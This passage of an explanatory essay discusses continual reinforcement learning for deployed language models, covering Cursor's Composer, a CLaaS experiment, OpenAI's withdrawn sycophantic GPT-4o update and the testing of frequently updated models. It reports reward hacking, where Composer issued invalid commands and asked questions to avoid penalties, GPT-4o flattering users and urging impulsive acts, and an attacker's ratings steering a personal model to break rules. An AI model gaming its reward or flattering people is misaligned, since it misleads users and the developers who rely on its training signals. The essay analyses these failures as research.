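| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | After about ten weeks | Many sources, including users' ratings | Everyone who uses the model |

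The two systems closest to Clarion in speed learn mainly from text, whereas Clarion learns from the results of its actions. Cursor's models also learn from the results of their actions, with real users, but the updates come hours later and apply to everyone at once. CLaaS combines rewards, single attempts and fast updates, though so far only in a small experiment with an automatic checker. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons why weight updates during use are rare. They usually cause catastrophic forgetting, and even without it, the little useful data available would support only very small changes.

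### Scarce, late and misleading feedback

The simulated submarine gets a definite signal when it hits a mine, but a language model in use has to rely on indirect signs of success. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. It can therefore record a good suggestion as rejected because the programmer stopped to answer the phone, or a bad one as accepted even though the programmer deleted it a minute later. Such errors may average out over hundreds of millions of requests, but a model that learned from one person would have far fewer requests to average over.

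Feedback also comes later as tasks get longer. Composer's users normally respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for hours, which will make responses rarer but clearer, because users will be judging finished work.

When a reward is delayed, a system can learn from changes in its estimate of future reward before the result is known. Clarion's Q-learning does this when a turn leads to a position with a higher Q-value. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, suggest the same approach for rewards that arrive too late to assign credit directly. PPO can supply these estimates for a language model, but if no reward ever arrives, the model has nothing to learn from.

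A model can also earn rewards in ways its developer did not intend, a problem known as reward hacking. Composer has to issue commands in an exact format to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, and Composer began to produce invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the chance of success is 20 per cent. A real attempt then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while an invalid command carries no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

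The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid losing reward for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Asking is often the right thing, so no single question looked wrong. But the share of responses with edits fell steeply, and Cursor changed the reward to stop the decline.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in real use than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Programmers who are trying to finish their work will notice and complain, and each complaint helps fix the reward. This works well when the cheating annoys people but fails when they like the result.

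### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several rewards, such as those for correct, helpful and safe answers. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

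A reward that is useful in small amounts can do this. Suppose, for example, that the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Training favours the flattering answer once ratings count for more than about 43 per cent. Below that, it still favours the frank answer, and the ratings may help in other ways, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This threshold is hard to predict, particularly when a developer tests each change separately. OpenAI had tested its changes this way, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The company's early assessment was that several of them, including changes to memory and to the freshness of the training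 data, may have contributed.

The update then did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. The A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the company had used in training, so it was unlikely to show that the ratings were misleading. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

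OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. This supports Sun's argument that explicit guidance works faster than retraining.

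In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would be a better signal but a slower one, because a person can rate an answer in a second but may need months to find out that it was bad advice. A system that learns in real time has only the immediate ratings to learn from, even when later feedback would contradict them.

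### Shared weights and personal weights

The most direct way to stop one person's experience from changing everyone else's model is to give each person a separate model. In a common format, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a million personal copies would need 16 million gigabytes. Adapters of the size described earlier would reduce this to about 128,000 gigabytes, which is manageable. Training costs more than storage. In the CLaaS experiment, one processor ran the model and a second of the same type only trained it.

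Personal weights would ease privacy concerns. A shared model trained on one company's code might later reproduce some of it for a competitor, and the developer could not simply delete the code from the weights. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by researchers at Huawei, lists privacy, computing power, cost and latency as limits on updating models for industry. According to the survey, these limits also restrict what a developer can observe, so the training signal often fails to match the model's purpose.

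But there is less feedback to train personal weights on. Composer's cycle uses billions of tokens because the signal is noisy, and an agent that handled 10 million tokens a day would take 100 days to produce one billion. CLaaS managed with 100 scenarios, which suggests that clear feedback can make up for having little of it. Cursor is exploring a compromise in which it would adapt Composer to a particular organisation or kind of work. An organisation supplies more feedback than one person, and if it had its own adapter, its code would not have to be used to train anyone else's model.

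Whoever controls the feedback gains some control over the model. One person's ratings have little effect on a model trained on ratings from millions of people, but they would determine what a personal model learns. In the CLaaS experiment, the reward came from a checker that had access to the developer's rules. If the reward had come from the attacker's ratings instead, the same system would have trained the defender to break those rules.

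### Testing a model that keeps changing

Behdin and colleagues at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute argue that many systems should never stop learning. Like Sutton, they start from the premise that the world is so large that any fixed set of weights could be improved. The world also keeps changing, partly because of what the agent does. People's goals change too, and situations arise that training didn't cover. If a reliable reward is still available after release, an agent that ignores it performs worse than it needs to.

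They allow for exceptions. A program that has solved the game of draughts has nothing left to learn, and an agent with no trustworthy reward cannot learn safely. Their best commercial example besides Cursor Tab is Lyft, a ride-hailing company that in 2021 introduced a system for matching drivers with passengers that kept learning from the results. Each match moves a car and changes which matches are possible next, so it is hard to prepare for every situation in advance. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than 30 million dollars.

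The examples support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. A completed ride is close to what Lyft wants, and an accepted suggestion is fairly close to what a programmer wants, but a thumbs-up for a chatbot's medical advice is much further from what the patient needs. The paper itself requires that a trustworthy reward exist, and much of what people ask of general language models may not meet that condition.

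Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed model becomes less reliable as the world changes after its training, and that people then have to retrain it, which has its own risks. This is their reply to the objection that a fixed model is safer because its developer can test it thoroughly. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping an older version ready to take over. Lyft alternated between its old and new systems in live use before it released the new one everywhere.

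Jiang and colleagues also propose updating models repeatedly, but as separate versions. When monitoring shows that a model needs an update, developers choose how to train it and compare the result with earlier versions on the same tests. They release the new version only if the risk of losing old abilities is acceptable and they can return to an earlier version. A log records what changed, why, who approved it and what effect it had. Jiang and colleagues reviewed more than 20 models for coding, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law, and found that developers rarely combine these practices into a workflow that others could reuse.

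The two positions overlap, since Behdin and colleagues accept that regular retraining is a form of continual learning. They disagree about who should decide when to update. Behdin and colleagues want the agent to decide from its own experience, while Jiang and colleagues want people to approve each version. The GPT-4o update only partly supports human approval, because people approved it despite the doubts of some of their own testers. It is stronger evidence that a developer must be able to return to an earlier version. OpenAI could do this easily because it knew exactly which update had caused the trouble.

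Catching problems becomes harder as updates become more frequent. The problem with GPT-4o took about two days of general use to become clear. On a five-hour cycle, Cursor could release nine more versions in that time, each trained on people's responses to the one before. Small losses can also go undetected. Suppose that each version is 0.2 points worse than the last on some ability, and that the tests can detect only losses of at least 1 point. Each version would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but after a week and 33 versions the model would have lost 6.6 points. A developer can catch this by also comparing every version with a fixed older one, if the tests measure the ability in question.

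A model that learned at Clarion's speed could not be tested this way, because there would be no pause between versions. A developer would have to test how the model learns instead. They could put many copies through different simulated experiences, including hostile users and misleading rewards, and measure how far each copy strays. The CLaaS experiment did this on a small scale by running the same method nine times, with the scenarios in three different orders. SDPO's final scores varied little between runs, while REINFORCE++'s varied about seven times as much. Methods can therefore differ in predictability as well as in how much they learn, and a developer who cannot check every version has reason to prefer the more predictable one.
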